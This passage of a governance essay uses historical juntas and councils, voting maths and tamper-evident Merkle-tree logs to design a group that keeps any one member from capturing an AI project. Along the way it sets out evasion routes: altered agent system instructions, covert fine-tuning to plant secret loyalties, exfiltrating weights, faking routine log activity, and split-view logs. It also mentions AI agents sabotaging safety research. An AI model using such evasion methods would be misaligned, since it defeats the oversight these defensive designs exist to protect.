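An arrest similar to Beria's took place in China in October 1976, less than a month after Mao's death. Troops of the Central Guard Unit seized the Gang of Four, the radical faction around Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. A coalition of veteran revolutionaries and Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, gave the order. According to Shih, Torigian's research indicates that the four had no plan to replace Hua and expected to share power with him.

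Hua didn't last long either. At the army's anniversary celebration in August 1977, a giant portrait of Deng Xiaoping appeared above the stage, and the whole crowd stood and applauded. Deng had been back at work for less than a month, and Hua was still the country's leader. The party centre issued a notice calling the event a serious political incident, but staff officers mocked it. Deng chaired the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, from 1981 to 1989. He never took the title of party leader, but he and other elders removed two men who held it.

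Scholars disagree about whether China had a collective leadership after that. Torigian says that Deng had no interest in sharing power, and quotes the party elder Li Rui, who called him "half a Mao Zedong". Meng treats twentieth-century China as a highly institutionalised dictatorship, with settled norms for promoting leaders. Egorov and Sonin say the party coped with succession from 1976 to 2019. These judgements conflict less than they seem, because Deng's successors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, lacked his standing with the generals. Under them, the members of the Politburo Standing Committee each ran their own area of policy and settled major questions together. It is much harder to establish what they could learn about one another's private conduct. The party's discipline inspectors held the files on corruption.

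Xi Jinping became head of the party and of the military commission in November 2012. The Standing Committee shrank from nine members to seven, and the domestic security chief no longer had a seat on it. Corruption investigators then brought down Zhou Yongkang, who had held that seat, and two retired vice-chairmen of the military commission. The party named Xi its "core" in 2016. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader with a Standing Committee made up of allies. Most of these steps had a respectable reason. Corruption was a real problem, and the presidency was the only one of Xi's three main posts that had a term limit.

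The military commission had seven members in October 2022, including Xi. Li Shangfu lost his place in 2023, and Miao Hua and He Weidong lost theirs in 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman and a longtime ally of Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The only original members left were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who ran discipline inspection in the armed forces. The generals may have been corrupt, disloyal, or merely powerful enough to worry Xi. Outsiders can't tell which, and quite possibly some of the generals' colleagues couldn't either.

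### Four commanders in Chile

The junta that seized power in Chile in September 1973 had four members, each the head of his own force: Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the national police. The army was by far the largest force, but sailors and airmen took their orders from their own chiefs.

The commanders at first talked of rotating the presidency. Instead, Pinochet became Supreme Chief of the Nation in June 1974 and President of the Republic that December, and many scholars have concluded that he turned the junta into a personal dictatorship. Robert Barros (2002) disagrees in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, citing the junta's own records. The decree that gave Pinochet executive power left legislation and constitutional change to the four commanders, who had to be unanimous, so any one of them could block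 a law. Each service also ran its own promotions, so Pinochet could not gradually gain control of the navy by promoting his supporters.

The commanders could see more of each other's lawmaking than of the secret police. Officers from every service examined each bill, and it needed all four signatures, so no commander could legislate without the others knowing. The DINA, the secret police agency founded in 1974, formally belonged to the junta, but its chief, Manuel Contreras, reported to Pinochet. The regime dissolved it in 1977, after its agents murdered the exiled politician Orlando Letelier in Washington, which brought American pressure.

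The arrangement came under severe strain in July 1978, when the other three commanders dismissed Leigh after he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for returning to civilian rule. Most of the air force's generals left with him. Scholars who see a personal dictatorship treat this as the moment Pinochet won. Barros argues that the junta survived, because Pinochet had needed the other commanders to join him in dismissing Leigh, the air force kept its seat, and Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, had the same veto.

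Under the junta's 1980 constitution, Chileans voted in October 1988 on whether to give Pinochet another eight years, and rejected him by about 56% to 44%. Matthei told reporters that night that the opposition had won, before the government had admitted it, and the other commanders refused Pinochet the emergency powers he wanted. But the opposition had run its own count and foreign governments were watching, so the junta was policing itself under outside pressure. The years before 1980 are better evidence of how the junta policed itself, but they also include the regime's worst killings, which the commanders' vetoes did nothing to prevent.

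Separate forces matter because a ruler has no reason to make concessions to an ally who has none. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) models this as a game. An ally first decides whether to build an organisation of his own, which reduces his payoff by c but gives him a share f of the value of office, O, and a chance v of overthrowing the ruler. The ruler then decides whether to grant him a concession worth t, and the ally decides whether to rebel. An ally who has built nothing can't rebel successfully, so the ruler gives him nothing and keeps O rather than O − t.

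With invented figures, let O be 100, c be 10 and f be 0.3. An ally who arms himself and then keeps the peace gets 30 − 10 = 20, which is better than nothing. But arming creates the opposite danger. Once he has the means, he does better to rebel whenever

(v − f) × O > r

where r is the cost of rebelling. The concession t drops out because he keeps it either way. If v is 0.5 and r is 15, rebelling gains him 20 for a cost of 15, so he rebels however well the ruler treats him.

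Magaloni's solution is a party that controls appointments and that everyone expects to last, so that loyal allies can count on a career. Chile's junta had no such party, but its commanders led armed services that were much older than the coup and that they did not owe to Pinochet. Meng and colleagues similarly argue that a party can restrain a ruler if it existed before his regime took power, but usually serves him if he founded it in office. On the invented committee, an official who ran a data centre before joining would have firmer control of it than an official to whom the executive had lent one.

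### The member who runs security

Beria could eavesdrop on his colleagues, who could not do the same to him. In 1964 the KGB put Khrushchev's guards at the disposal of those plotting against him. In Chile, the DINA worked for only one of the junta's four commanders, and in China, discipline inspectors held files that could end almost any career. In each country, whoever controlled the security services gained information as well as force, and that information was often about old offences unrelated to the current dispute.

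A shared log would remove part of this advantage, but somebody has to run the servers and hire the guards. Suppose one official's staff do this for the invented committee. They can see who opens which entries, so they can tell him when two of his colleagues have spent a morning reading his. If he has something to hide, that warning would be more useful to him than the entries themselves.

The Soviet episodes raise a more awkward problem for mutual transparency. The plotters of 1953 succeeded because Beria could not see what they were doing. If the nine could see everything, an executive who had begun to defect would see her colleagues asking the AI how to cut off her access, and she could act first. To respond safely, the other eight need a way to confer without her seeing, but a faction of five planning a capture would want the same thing. Allowing private meetings only for talk, without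 the AI, would at least keep everyone's use of the most dangerous tool visible.

### Small steps and replaced allies

Each of Xi's promotions and Pinochet's titles fell short of a coup but made the next step easier, and colleagues who might have resisted the whole series had to decide about one step at a time. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models this problem. A dictator's allies see his actions only imperfectly and a coup is risky, so he can sometimes gain power at their expense without provoking one. In a contested dictatorship, the threat of a coup still restrains him. If he accumulates enough power, the dictatorship becomes established, and his allies can no longer credibly threaten him.

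Suppose the executive on the hypothetical committee starts with 0.30 of the relevant power and each month moves another 0.02 to AI agents that answer only to her. Confronting her would harm her colleagues as much as losing 0.05, through delays and the risk of defeat, so no single month's transfer is worth a confrontation. After ten months she has taken 0.20, four times the loss a confrontation would have caused. She now holds 0.50, the most she can hold while her colleagues are still able to remove her.

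Colleagues with perfect foresight would act in the first month, but real colleagues don't know whether more transfers will follow the first, and she can always promise that none will. Besides adding up the transfers in the log, they could agree beforehand on a total that no member may exceed, say 0.35, so that even a tiny transfer counts as a breach if it crosses the limit. Nobody can measure power that precisely, so in practice they would have to limit things they can count, such as the number of AI agents or data centres that one member alone controls.

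Replacing allies works in the same piecemeal way, and it also changes who judges the executive. Say five of the nine can expel a member, and the executive in effect picks the replacement. With four supporters she has five votes, and she expels an opponent. The newcomer gives her six. She still needs only five, so she can now do without any one of her original four supporters. Zhukov saved Khrushchev in June 1957 and was out of office by the end of October. Zhang Youxia's long alliance with Xi didn't protect him either.

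The members who cast the first vote ought to foresee this, as the weaker men do in the model of Beria's fall. Often they don't, or they dislike the first victim too much to care. A ruler who removes his colleagues usually suffers for it. Egorov and Sonin observe that dictators tend to end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates and too little information. A member with sole use of very capable AI advisers might avoid much of that harm, which would remove one of the few natural checks on the process.

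### How much three countries can show

The Soviet Union, China and Chile are useful cases because they are well documented and differ in who commanded the troops. But they weren't selected at random, and it is possible to find three countries that fit any theory about dictators. The three Soviet episodes also aren't independent, since many of the same men took part in them.

If Barros is right, the single case of Chile is enough to refute the claim that members of a dictatorship can never bind one another with rules. Torigian generalises from places where rules should have been strong. The Soviet and Chinese parties had elaborate procedures, and both had just lived through the rule of one overpowering man. If rules counted for little there, they probably count for little in most dictatorships. That inference is sensible for anyone who accepts the premise, which Shih only partly does. But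 three countries are too few to show whether a unanimity rule backed by separate forces would hold in a fifth of cases or in four fifths.

The record also has gaps. Torigian describes all work on elite politics in closed regimes as only the most recent draft. He recalls that a Chinese scholar once scolded the historian Roderick MacFarquhar for leaving out a meeting. MacFarquhar replied that he hadn't known about it.

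Applying these cases to AI requires further assumptions. *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, by Meng and Paine, argues that regimes founded in rebellion last long because their leaders and commanders learned to trust one another's promises during the fighting. The Soviet and Chinese leaderships had this shared history, which a committee of rival executives and officials would lack. The rulers in all three countries also depended on guards, pilots and generals who could change sides. In 1957, the crews of the planes that brought the Central Committee to Moscow chose to obey Zhukov. If AI systems had flown those planes, whoever trained the systems would have decided in advance whom they obeyed.

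## Choosing the members and the voting rule

Stalin's heirs did not choose one another, and they made up many of their rules as they went along. The founders of a controlling group for AI, like the founders of a collegial executive, can decide in advance who the members will be, how they will vote and who will command the troops. Four councils from three countries show what can go wrong.

Switzerland's Federal Council has had seven equal members since 1848. Uruguay twice tried a council of nine. The first shared executive power with a president from 1919 until the president overthrew it in 1933. The second governed without a president from 1952 until a constitutional reform abolished it in 1967. France's five-member Directory lasted from 1795 to 1799, when two of its members helped Napoleon Bonaparte overthrow it. The three countries differed in much more than their rules, so these cases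 are better evidence of how a rule can fail than of whether one works.

### How many members

Suppose each member of a group would join a plot with probability 0.2, independently of the others. In a group of three, two plotters make a majority. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and the chance of three is 0.2³ = 0.008, so plotters hold a majority about 10% of the time. The same calculation gives 6% for a group of five, 3% for seven and 2% for nine.

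Adding members makes a plotting majority less likely here only because each member is more likely to be loyal than not. If each had a 60% chance of joining a plot, the chance of a plotting majority would rise from 65% in a group of three to 73% in a group of nine. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who will try to capture the AI alone. If each member has a 20% chance of being willing to plot, the chance that at least one is willing is 49% in a group of three and 87% in a group of nine. Enlarging a group therefore makes it safer only if no member can capture the AI alone.

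The Directory's small size made it easier to capture. In September 1797, after royalists had done well in elections, three of the five directors used troops to purge the legislature and remove their two colleagues. They deported François Barthélemy, while Lazare Carnot escaped abroad. In a council of nine, the three would have needed two more accomplices to form a majority.

The voting rule affects a group's speed more than the number of seats does, although the usual objection to large groups is that they are slow. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of answering an urgent question within an hour. If everyone has to answer, a group of three is ready within the hour 73% of the time and a group of nine only 39% of the time. If a majority is enough, the figures are 97% for three and 99.9% for nine, because the larger group can more easily do without members who don't answer.

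This leaves out arguments among the members. The Uruguayan political scientist Chasquetti, in *Tres experimentos constitucionales*, describes the later council as slow and inefficient, with long debates and heavy lobbying before each decision. But he dates the worst of this to the years after 1959, when rival factions shared the majority party's six seats. From 1955 to 1959 a single faction had held all six. The council had nine members throughout, so its divisions probably did more harm than its size, although the economy was also much worse after 1959.

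### Who appoints and removes them

The 2% figure for a group of nine depends on the members deciding independently, which they won't do if they all owe their seats to one person. Suppose the executive on the invented committee picked the other eight. She plots with probability 0.2. If she does, each appointee joins her with probability 0.8, and if she doesn't, each would join a plot with probability only 0.05. Each appointee's overall chance of plotting is

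0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2

which is the same as before, so nobody who vetted the eight one by one would notice anything wrong. But when she plots she needs only four of them, and she gets at least four 99% of the time. The chance of a plotting majority is therefore about 20%, ten times the earlier figure. For a group of three chosen in the same way it is about 19%, so the six additional members add no protection at all.

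The committee could have a milder form of this problem without anyone planning it. If its four officials all owe their jobs to the same head of state and follow him as the executive's appointees followed her, the chance of a plotting majority is about 8%, even if the five executives are fully independent.

A rule that requires someone's consent is weak if the person seeking consent can replace whoever gives it. Under Uruguay's *Constitucion de la Republica* (1918), nobody had to obey an order from the president unless the responsible minister had signed it. But the president appointed and dismissed the ministers who dealt with the army and the police.

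In Switzerland, the two chambers of parliament sit together and elect each of the seven councillors separately, by secret ballot, for four years. The councillors don't choose their colleagues and can't expel them. Parliament can't remove a councillor mid-term either, but it can refuse to re-elect one, which it has done four times since 1848. A councillor can therefore vote against the other six without risking her seat before the next election. But a bad member may stay for years, far longer than capturing AI would take, so a controlling group would need a quicker way to cut off a member's access.

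Parliament gave all seven seats to one party, the Radicals, until 1891. The Radicals then shared power because of pressure from outside the council. Since 1874, citizens had been able to force a popular vote on new federal laws, and the Catholic Conservatives used this to obstruct the government until the Radicals gave them a seat.

Voters directly elected Uruguay's first council. Members served six-year terms, and a third of the seats came up for election every two years. In each election, the leading party won two seats and the runner-up won one, so a party with three of the nine seats had to win two elections to reach a majority of five. Staggered terms give the losing side time to react, but they also keep members in office after the public has turned against them.

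*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build AI that matches people in every cognitive area. It proposes a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over key decisions. One model for this board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, which guarantees some variety, but three is still a majority of five. The report largely leaves aside the danger of concentrated power. A group formed to prevent capture would want a stricter limit, so that no person or organisation could fill enough seats to reach the approval threshold or come close to it.

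Independent appointment doesn't guarantee loyalty to the rules. The French legislature chose the directors, and in May 1799 it chose Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who had turned down a seat in 1795 because he disliked the constitution. Six months later he and one other director helped destroy it.

### Rotating the chair and dividing the work

The Swiss presidency rotates every year, by custom in order of seniority, and carries no authority over the other six councillors. The French directors each took the chair for three months. In Uruguay's later council, the first four members from the majority party each presided for a year, so the opposition never had a turn, according to Ortega's *El Consejo Nacional de Administración de la República Oriental del Uruguay (1919-1933)* (2019).

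A chair usually sets the agenda and speaks for the group, and outsiders come to treat the chair as its head. Short terms stop one person from using these advantages to build a following, but they also mean somewhat less experienced chairs, and foreign governments have to get to know somebody new each year. Rotation also ensures that any member plotting to take control will eventually become chair. With nine members and one-year terms, everybody will have held the position within nine years, so it should carry no power that would be dangerous in the hands of the worst member.

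The division of everyday work probably matters more. Each Swiss councillor runs a government department, often for many years. The councillors decide important matters together, and other departments can comment in writing on a proposal before the decision. This provides modest mutual transparency, but only about what a department chooses to propose. In 1990 a parliamentary inquiry exposed P-26, a secret organisation preparing to resist a foreign occupation. It had developed around the military department, outside the control of parliament or the government.

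Uruguay's first council instead barred its members from giving orders individually and had ministers run the departments on its behalf. This prevents any member from building a private domain, but the ministers soon know more than the council does. If the hypothetical nine-member committee did the same, its hired managers would know more about training runs than any member. If members run the departments themselves, whoever runs security gains the advantage that Beria had over his colleagues. A compromise would be to let members keep the portfolios that need long experience but rotate the security portfolio.

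### How large a majority

Raising the approval threshold makes a plot harder to carry out, but it also blocks more sound proposals. The table is for a hypothetical group of nine members, each with an independent 20% chance of joining a plot and 80% chance of voting for a sound proposal.

| Votes needed | Chance that enough members would plot | Chance that a sound proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 98% |
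| 6 | 0.3% | 91% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 13% |

Requiring six votes instead of five seems worthwhile. Requiring all nine blocks almost seven in eight sound proposals for a further reduction in risk that hardly matters. Real members would talk first and amend a proposal until more of them could accept it, so unanimity would block fewer sound proposals than the table shows. But under unanimity, each member could demand something in return for her vote.

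The threshold also has to be larger than the biggest bloc. In both of Uruguay's councils the leading party normally held six of the nine seats, so a two-thirds rule gave the other three members no protection if the six agreed. Under a simple majority, the invented committee's five executives could pass anything without any official's vote. A threshold of six would force them to win over at least one official, and would cut the 8% risk from officials with a shared patron to just under 3%.

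A low quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, can undo the protection a voting rule gives. Uruguay's first council could meet with five of its nine members. If a majority of those present is enough to decide, three members could then act for all nine, and on the table's assumptions the chance of at least three plotters among nine is 26%. The full council could reverse a resolution passed this way by majority vote, but nobody can reverse the copying of model weights. An AI project should therefore base its approval thresholds on the full membership rather than on the number present.

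If the quorum is high, a few members can paralyse the group by leaving. The Directory needed three of its five members to conduct business. On 9 November 1799 Sieyès and his ally Roger Ducos resigned as planned, and the plotters pressed a third director, Paul Barras, into resigning too. The two who refused, Louis-Jérôme Gohier and Jean-François Moulin, were too few to act lawfully, and soldiers held them in their palace. The next day troops drove out the lower house, and Bonaparte soon ruled France.

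Different decisions can have different voting thresholds. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for decisions that the board can reverse, such as adopting a new test for models, and a larger majority for those it may be unable to reverse, such as putting a newly trained model to work inside the project or restarting training after a pause. She would make stopping much easier than starting by letting any technical employee halt a training run for a short time, with longer halts requiring more senior approval. A controlling group could copy this, because a needless pause delays work by hours or days, while a capture may be permanent. But a member who is falling behind could keep calling halts to hold up everyone else, so the group would have to limit how often one person can call them.

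Changes to the rules need a high but achievable threshold. Amending the French constitution of 1795 required three separate proposals at least three years apart. This left critics no lawful way to get a new system soon, and historians often list it among the reasons for the coup of 1799, along with war, empty finances and the government's growing dependence on generals. In Uruguay in 1933, an amendment needed two thirds of both chambers in two successive legislatures. Later constitutions allowed easier routes that ended in a popular vote. Voters refused to bring back a single president in 1958 and 1962 but agreed in 1966, so the second council, unlike the first, ended without a coup.

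### Who controls the troops and the computers

In 1913, José Batlle y Ordóñez, president of Uruguay, proposed replacing the presidency with a board of nine. He feared that the country would one day have the bad luck to get a president who used the office's enormous powers to set up a dictatorship. His opponents suspected a scheme to keep his party in office forever. A 1917 compromise created a council but kept the president, who still commanded the armed forces and the police. The council ran most other areas of government, including education, public works, industry and finance. It proposed three candidates for each police chief post, but the president could dismiss a chief on his own.

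This worked fairly well for a decade. Ortega explains that Batlle's faction backed presidents with little political following of their own, to keep the two halves of the executive in balance. But Batlle died in 1929, and Gabriel Terra, a former council member who won the presidency in 1930, was more forceful. As the Depression deepened, he blamed the council for the country's troubles and complained that there were too many administrations and no government.

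Early in 1933 Terra proposed a referendum on abolishing the council, and his opponents in parliament blocked it. In March he declared that a revolt was brewing and used his emergency powers. According to Time, he brought the regiments he trusted most towards Montevideo, censored the press, and sent troops to take over the power stations and waterworks from the council's officials. The constitution obliged him to obey parliament's decision on emergency measures, and parliament told him to undo them all. On 31 March he dissolved parliament and the council and sent the police to arrest the councillors. One of them, the former president Baltasar Brum, resisted arrest with a revolver in each hand and later killed himself.

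The council fell even though Terra had to report emergency measures and his reasons for them to the council and parliament within 24 hours. The biographical article *Gabriel Terra* notes that people were well aware of his preparations but could not stop them. He needed only two uniformed units, one company of infantry and the Montevideo fire department. In terms of the balance-of-power condition, he could stay in control after all nine councillors had stopped cooperating with him.

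Terra's command of the police and army was only part of the reason. He also had the support of the smaller factions of his own party and of the largest faction of the rival National Party, whose leader, Luis Alberto de Herrera, had once chaired the council. Chasquetti puts much of the blame on a system that split power among too many factions. But by his own count the council was less divided in 1932 than it had been ten years earlier, and the final deadlock was between the president and parliament. Several other Latin American governments also fell during the Depression, and most of them had no such council.

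The council of 1952 governed without a president, so the constitution gave nobody personal command of the troops. It lasted through years of inflation and unrest before voters abolished it. Six years after Uruguay restored the presidency, President Juan María Bordaberry and the army dissolved parliament. Batlle would have predicted this, though one country's history is open to many other explanations.

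Altman (2020), in *Checking Executive Personalism*, tested whether rule by council had harmed Uruguayan democracy, as many historians believed. He built an artificial Uruguay to estimate how democratic the country would have been with a single leader throughout, compared it with the real one, and found that councils had neither harmed nor helped. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of councils, but a country's level of democracy only roughly indicates how easily one member of its government could seize control. Altman's earlier *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* (2008) concludes that similar institutions had different results in the two countries because the circumstances differed.

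To keep its directors away from military power, France barred them from commanding troops while in office and for two years afterwards, though the Directory still decided how to use the army. The directors therefore needed a general whenever they wanted force. In 1797 the majority of the directors relied on a general sent by Bonaparte, and in 1799 Sieyès relied on Bonaparte himself, who then pushed him aside. So taking force away from the members doesn't make them safe if someone outside the group has plenty of it.

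In Switzerland, no single person controls much armed force. The cantons run most of the police. The Federal Council can call up troops in an emergency, but it must summon parliament at once if it mobilises more than 4,000 troops or expects to need them for more than three weeks. In a major mobilisation, parliament elects the general. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2016) found broader support for limits of this kind in *Powersharing and Democratic Survival*, which examined power-sharing rules in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. Guaranteeing particular groups a place in government helped democracies to survive only after a recent civil conflict, whereas limits on leaders, such as independent courts, helped with or without one. However, the data come mostly from written rules, and Uruguay's excellent written rules did not prevent a coup.

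The invented committee's guards and computers are the equivalent of the police and army in Montevideo. Giving one member charge of both is efficient and makes it clear whom to blame, but it recreates Terra's position. The nine could instead require six votes to appoint or dismiss the head of security, and put the data centres under different members. If training a new model takes 60% of the project's computers and five members control 20% each, three of them have to cooperate. This protects less than it seems to, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and any of the five might manage it alone with a copy of the weights. That is one argument for splitting the keys to the weights. Control of the electricity supply needs the same care, since Terra answered critics who accused him of closing two newspapers by saying that his troops had only cut off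 their power.

### Whether to deliberate in private

The Swiss council meets behind closed doors, and its members are expected to defend its decisions in public even when they voted against them. Privacy lets people admit doubts and change their minds, and some decisions can't wait for a public debate. Chasquetti quotes the historian Benjamín Nahum, who thought that subjects such as exchange rates needed quick or confidential handling, which Uruguay's later council could rarely manage because it had to consult several factions first. An AI project would have similar secrets, such as the weak points in its security.

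Private meetings also help plotters, as they helped Sieyès and Bonaparte. The committee could withhold its discussions from the public but record them in minutes that all nine members can read. But a leak becomes more likely as more people can read the minutes. If each reader has a 5% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with three readers and 37% with nine, not counting their staff.

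The nine must also decide whether their votes will be open or secret. Open votes let members hold one another to their promises and notice when a faction is forming, but they also let a powerful member see whom to punish. A secret ballot would protect an official who wants to vote against the executive but is afraid she will survive the vote. But if she survives by one vote, the colleagues who had promised to oppose her won't know which of them changed sides.

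## Deciding what to record and keeping the record intact

A member who can't win six votes for something may do it without asking. The shared log should reveal this, but it covers only the events the group chose to record, and it is of little use if somebody can alter it unnoticed. Recording more isn't always better, because people speak less freely when they know there will be a transcript, and members of a group that records everything may do their real business elsewhere.

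### What each route leaves behind

The table lists the main ways a member could use an AI project for private advantage and, for each, the record the other members would need.

| What a member might do | What the log has to hold |
|---|---|
| Ask the AI for private help | The full request and answer, the model used, and the person behind the request |
| Change the model spec or the system instructions | The old and new wording, who changed it, and when the change took effect |
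| Train or fine-tune a model | The starting model, the data, the code, the resulting weights, and who gave the order |
| Copy or load the weights | Every copy, every machine that loads them, and how much data leaves the building |
| Take computing power | Which chips ran which job, for how long and for whom |
| Interfere with the logging | Every change to the logging software, its settings and the list of people who can alter it |

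System instructions are standing text that a model receives before any user's request. Changes to them are easier to overlook than changes to the model spec, because engineers edit them often. The executive on the invented committee could leave the spec unchanged and add one line to the instructions of the agents that guard the data centre, telling them to treat orders from her office as already approved.

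Recording a member's requests is harder than it looks because she seldom types them all herself. Her assistant's AI agent may start ten more agents, each sending its own requests. If the log records only the last agent in the chain, nobody can tell who it was acting for, so each entry has to be traceable to a person.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small amount of data. It can change a model's behaviour with little computing power, so it is hard to detect by tracking chip use. Suppose the committee's project has 100,000 chips, which provide 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If the logged jobs add up to only 16.3 million, half a million chip-hours are missing, about what 3,000 chips would use running all week, and somebody should find out where they went. But a fine-tuning run on 1,000 chips for ten hours takes 10,000 chip-hours, or 0.06% of the weekly total,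 which breakdowns and idle time would easily hide. Adding up chip-hours can therefore expose the secret training of a large new model, but probably not a small adjustment to an existing one, even though such an adjustment may be enough to plant a secret loyalty.

The weights can be copied out of the building quickly. If they fill 2 terabytes and the connection carries 10 gigabits a second, a complete copy takes 27 minutes. The log would record the transfer, but someone would have to check it within that time to stop the copy from being completed.

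The logging system should record changes to itself before they take effect, because a change that disables logging might otherwise go unrecorded. It also helps if the system adds an entry every minute, even when nothing has happened, so that an hour without entries means something is wrong and not just that nobody was working.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that holds even against a project's senior executives. The log needs to be just as strict. Senior people will have respectable reasons for wanting an exemption, such as legal advice, personnel matters or state secrets, but if they get one, the log won't cover the people it was meant to monitor.

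### What no log catches

The log won't capture a conversation in a car park. If the executive asks the head of training for a favour there, the log will show only that the head of training ordered a training run and gave a plausible reason. The executive can also think through a plan with another company's AI or a model whose weights anyone can download. If she has a copy of the company's own weights on computers that the group doesn't know about, the log won't record anything she does there.

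The group can make unregistered computers harder to hide by keeping an inventory of chips and monitoring electricity use. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, a thousand of them draw 1.5 megawatts. That would be easy to notice in an office block, but not in a data centre that already draws 150 megawatts.

A sudden stop in a member's usual entries would be a warning, but a careful member would keep them going. She could have an agent send the kind of routine requests she has always sent, so her record would look the same as before.

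Some gaps in the record are more serious than others. A conversation can't train a model or copy a file, so most plans for capture must involve the weights, the chips or the instructions at some point. A group can accept missing the conversations if it is confident of detecting that step. An unrecorded copy of the weights is unacceptable because the plotters can then continue without using anything the group can see.

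### What AI companies record now

Outsiders know little about how AI companies log their own use of their models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* cites the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, for the point that very little about internal deployment is public. The paper proposes written policies on who may use the most advanced internal systems and for what, a dedicated team to monitor that use, and a board to oversee that team. It also reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that most use the word "deploy" broadly enough to cover use inside a company. A regulator might therefore be able to request records of internal use without a new law, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

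A former OpenAI employee reviewed AI companies' public materials for the post *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* and became concerned that most internal use goes unmonitored, even when unreleased models write security-critical code or analyse safety test results. The post argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on anything that looks wrong. A stronger version would include systems that can intervene while the AI is still working.

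By 2026, companies were doing at least part of this. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, they use separate AI models to review transcripts of their agents' actions, and people then examine the activity these models flag. So some companies already keep much of the data a shared log would need.

But they are looking for an AI that misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging research into its own risks. An AI that faithfully carries out an executive's improper order isn't misbehaving in that sense, so a monitor would have to look for such orders specifically. The results presumably go to people who work for the executives, but under mutual transparency they would have to go to the executive's equals, who would need some assurance that nobody had edited the transcripts.

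### How to notice a changed record

Whoever runs the log's servers can get around ordinary passwords and permissions. Making the log tamper-evident doesn't stop the operator from changing an entry, but it lets anyone who wrote down a short number computed from the log before the change detect it.

The short number comes from a hash function, which turns data of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody is known to have found two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. This makes hashes useful for training data too. If the log holds the hash of the data that the committee approved, nobody can swap in a different file with the same name without the hashes differing.

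A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes of many entries into one. Take a log with eight entries:

1. The operator hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. He joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result. He does the same for 3 and 4, for 5 and 6, and for 7 and 8, which leaves four hashes.
3. He joins and hashes those four in pairs, which leaves two, one covering entries 1–4 and the other 5–8.
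4. He joins and hashes those two. The single hash that remains is the root.

The root depends on every entry, so changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries and sends this signed summary to all nine members.

A member can check that entry 3 is in the log without seeing the other seven entries. She asks the operator for three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1–2 and the one covering entries 5–8. She hashes entry 3 herself, then combines the result with the three hashes one at a time in that order. If the final hash matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as she has it.

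Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this proof. The proof for a log with 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. If the committee's staff and agents generate a million entries a day, the log will reach that size in just under three years, and a member will still be able to check any entry with a 960-byte proof. Without the tree, she would need the hashes of all the entries, about 34 gigabytes.

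A second proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of the log. Say the log had six entries last week and has eight now. The operator supplies the hashes covering entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The member combines the hashes for 1–4 and 5–6, which should give last week's root. She then combines 5–6 with 7–8 and joins the result to 1–4, which should give today's root. If the operator had altered entry 3 since last week, no set of hashes he could find would produce both roots. For the log of about a billion entries, this proof takes at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

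If the executive gets the operator to delete her Friday instruction on Saturday, any member whose computer saved Friday evening's summary will find that the operator can't connect it to Monday's. But if nobody's computer saved a summary between the instruction and the deletion, there is nothing to compare, and all the proofs will pass. The members' computers should therefore collect summaries automatically every few minutes.

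These proofs also don't reveal events that nobody entered. If the executive starts a training run and nobody logs it, or somebody logs it under a false description, the tree will still be consistent. To deal with missing entries, the group has to make it difficult to do anything without logging it. For about a decade, the web has used a system that tries to do this.

### The precedent of website certificates

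When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed statement in which one of many approved companies confirms that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder at one such company, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, issued hundreds of false certificates. Somebody used the one for Google to spy on email users in Iran. Google had no way of knowing about the certificate, since DigiNotar had not meant to issue it.

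Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy in 2013 called Certificate Transparency. Companies that issue certificates submit them to public logs built as Merkle trees. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Since 2018 Chrome has refused newly issued certificates that don't come with promises from more than one log. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they didn't ask for, and in 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued one for google.com without its knowledge.

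Browsers provide most of the protection against secret false certificates by rejecting any certificate that isn't logged. The logs alone can't stop someone from issuing one. A controlling group could similarly have its machines refuse to start a training run, load the weights or change a system instruction until they receive proof that the order is in the log. A promise to log the order within a day wouldn't be enough, because a day may be all the executive needs. Unregistered computers would not have this check, and whoever controls the software on the registered ones could remove it, so changes to that software should be logged too.

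### Two versions of one log

Once the machines require proof, a dishonest operator has a reason to keep two logs and present them to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose he is working with the executive. He gives the training machines a log that contains her Friday instruction, and they start the run. He shows the other eight members a log without it. Each version has valid proofs and grows properly from one day to the next, so no one who sees only one of them can find anything wrong.

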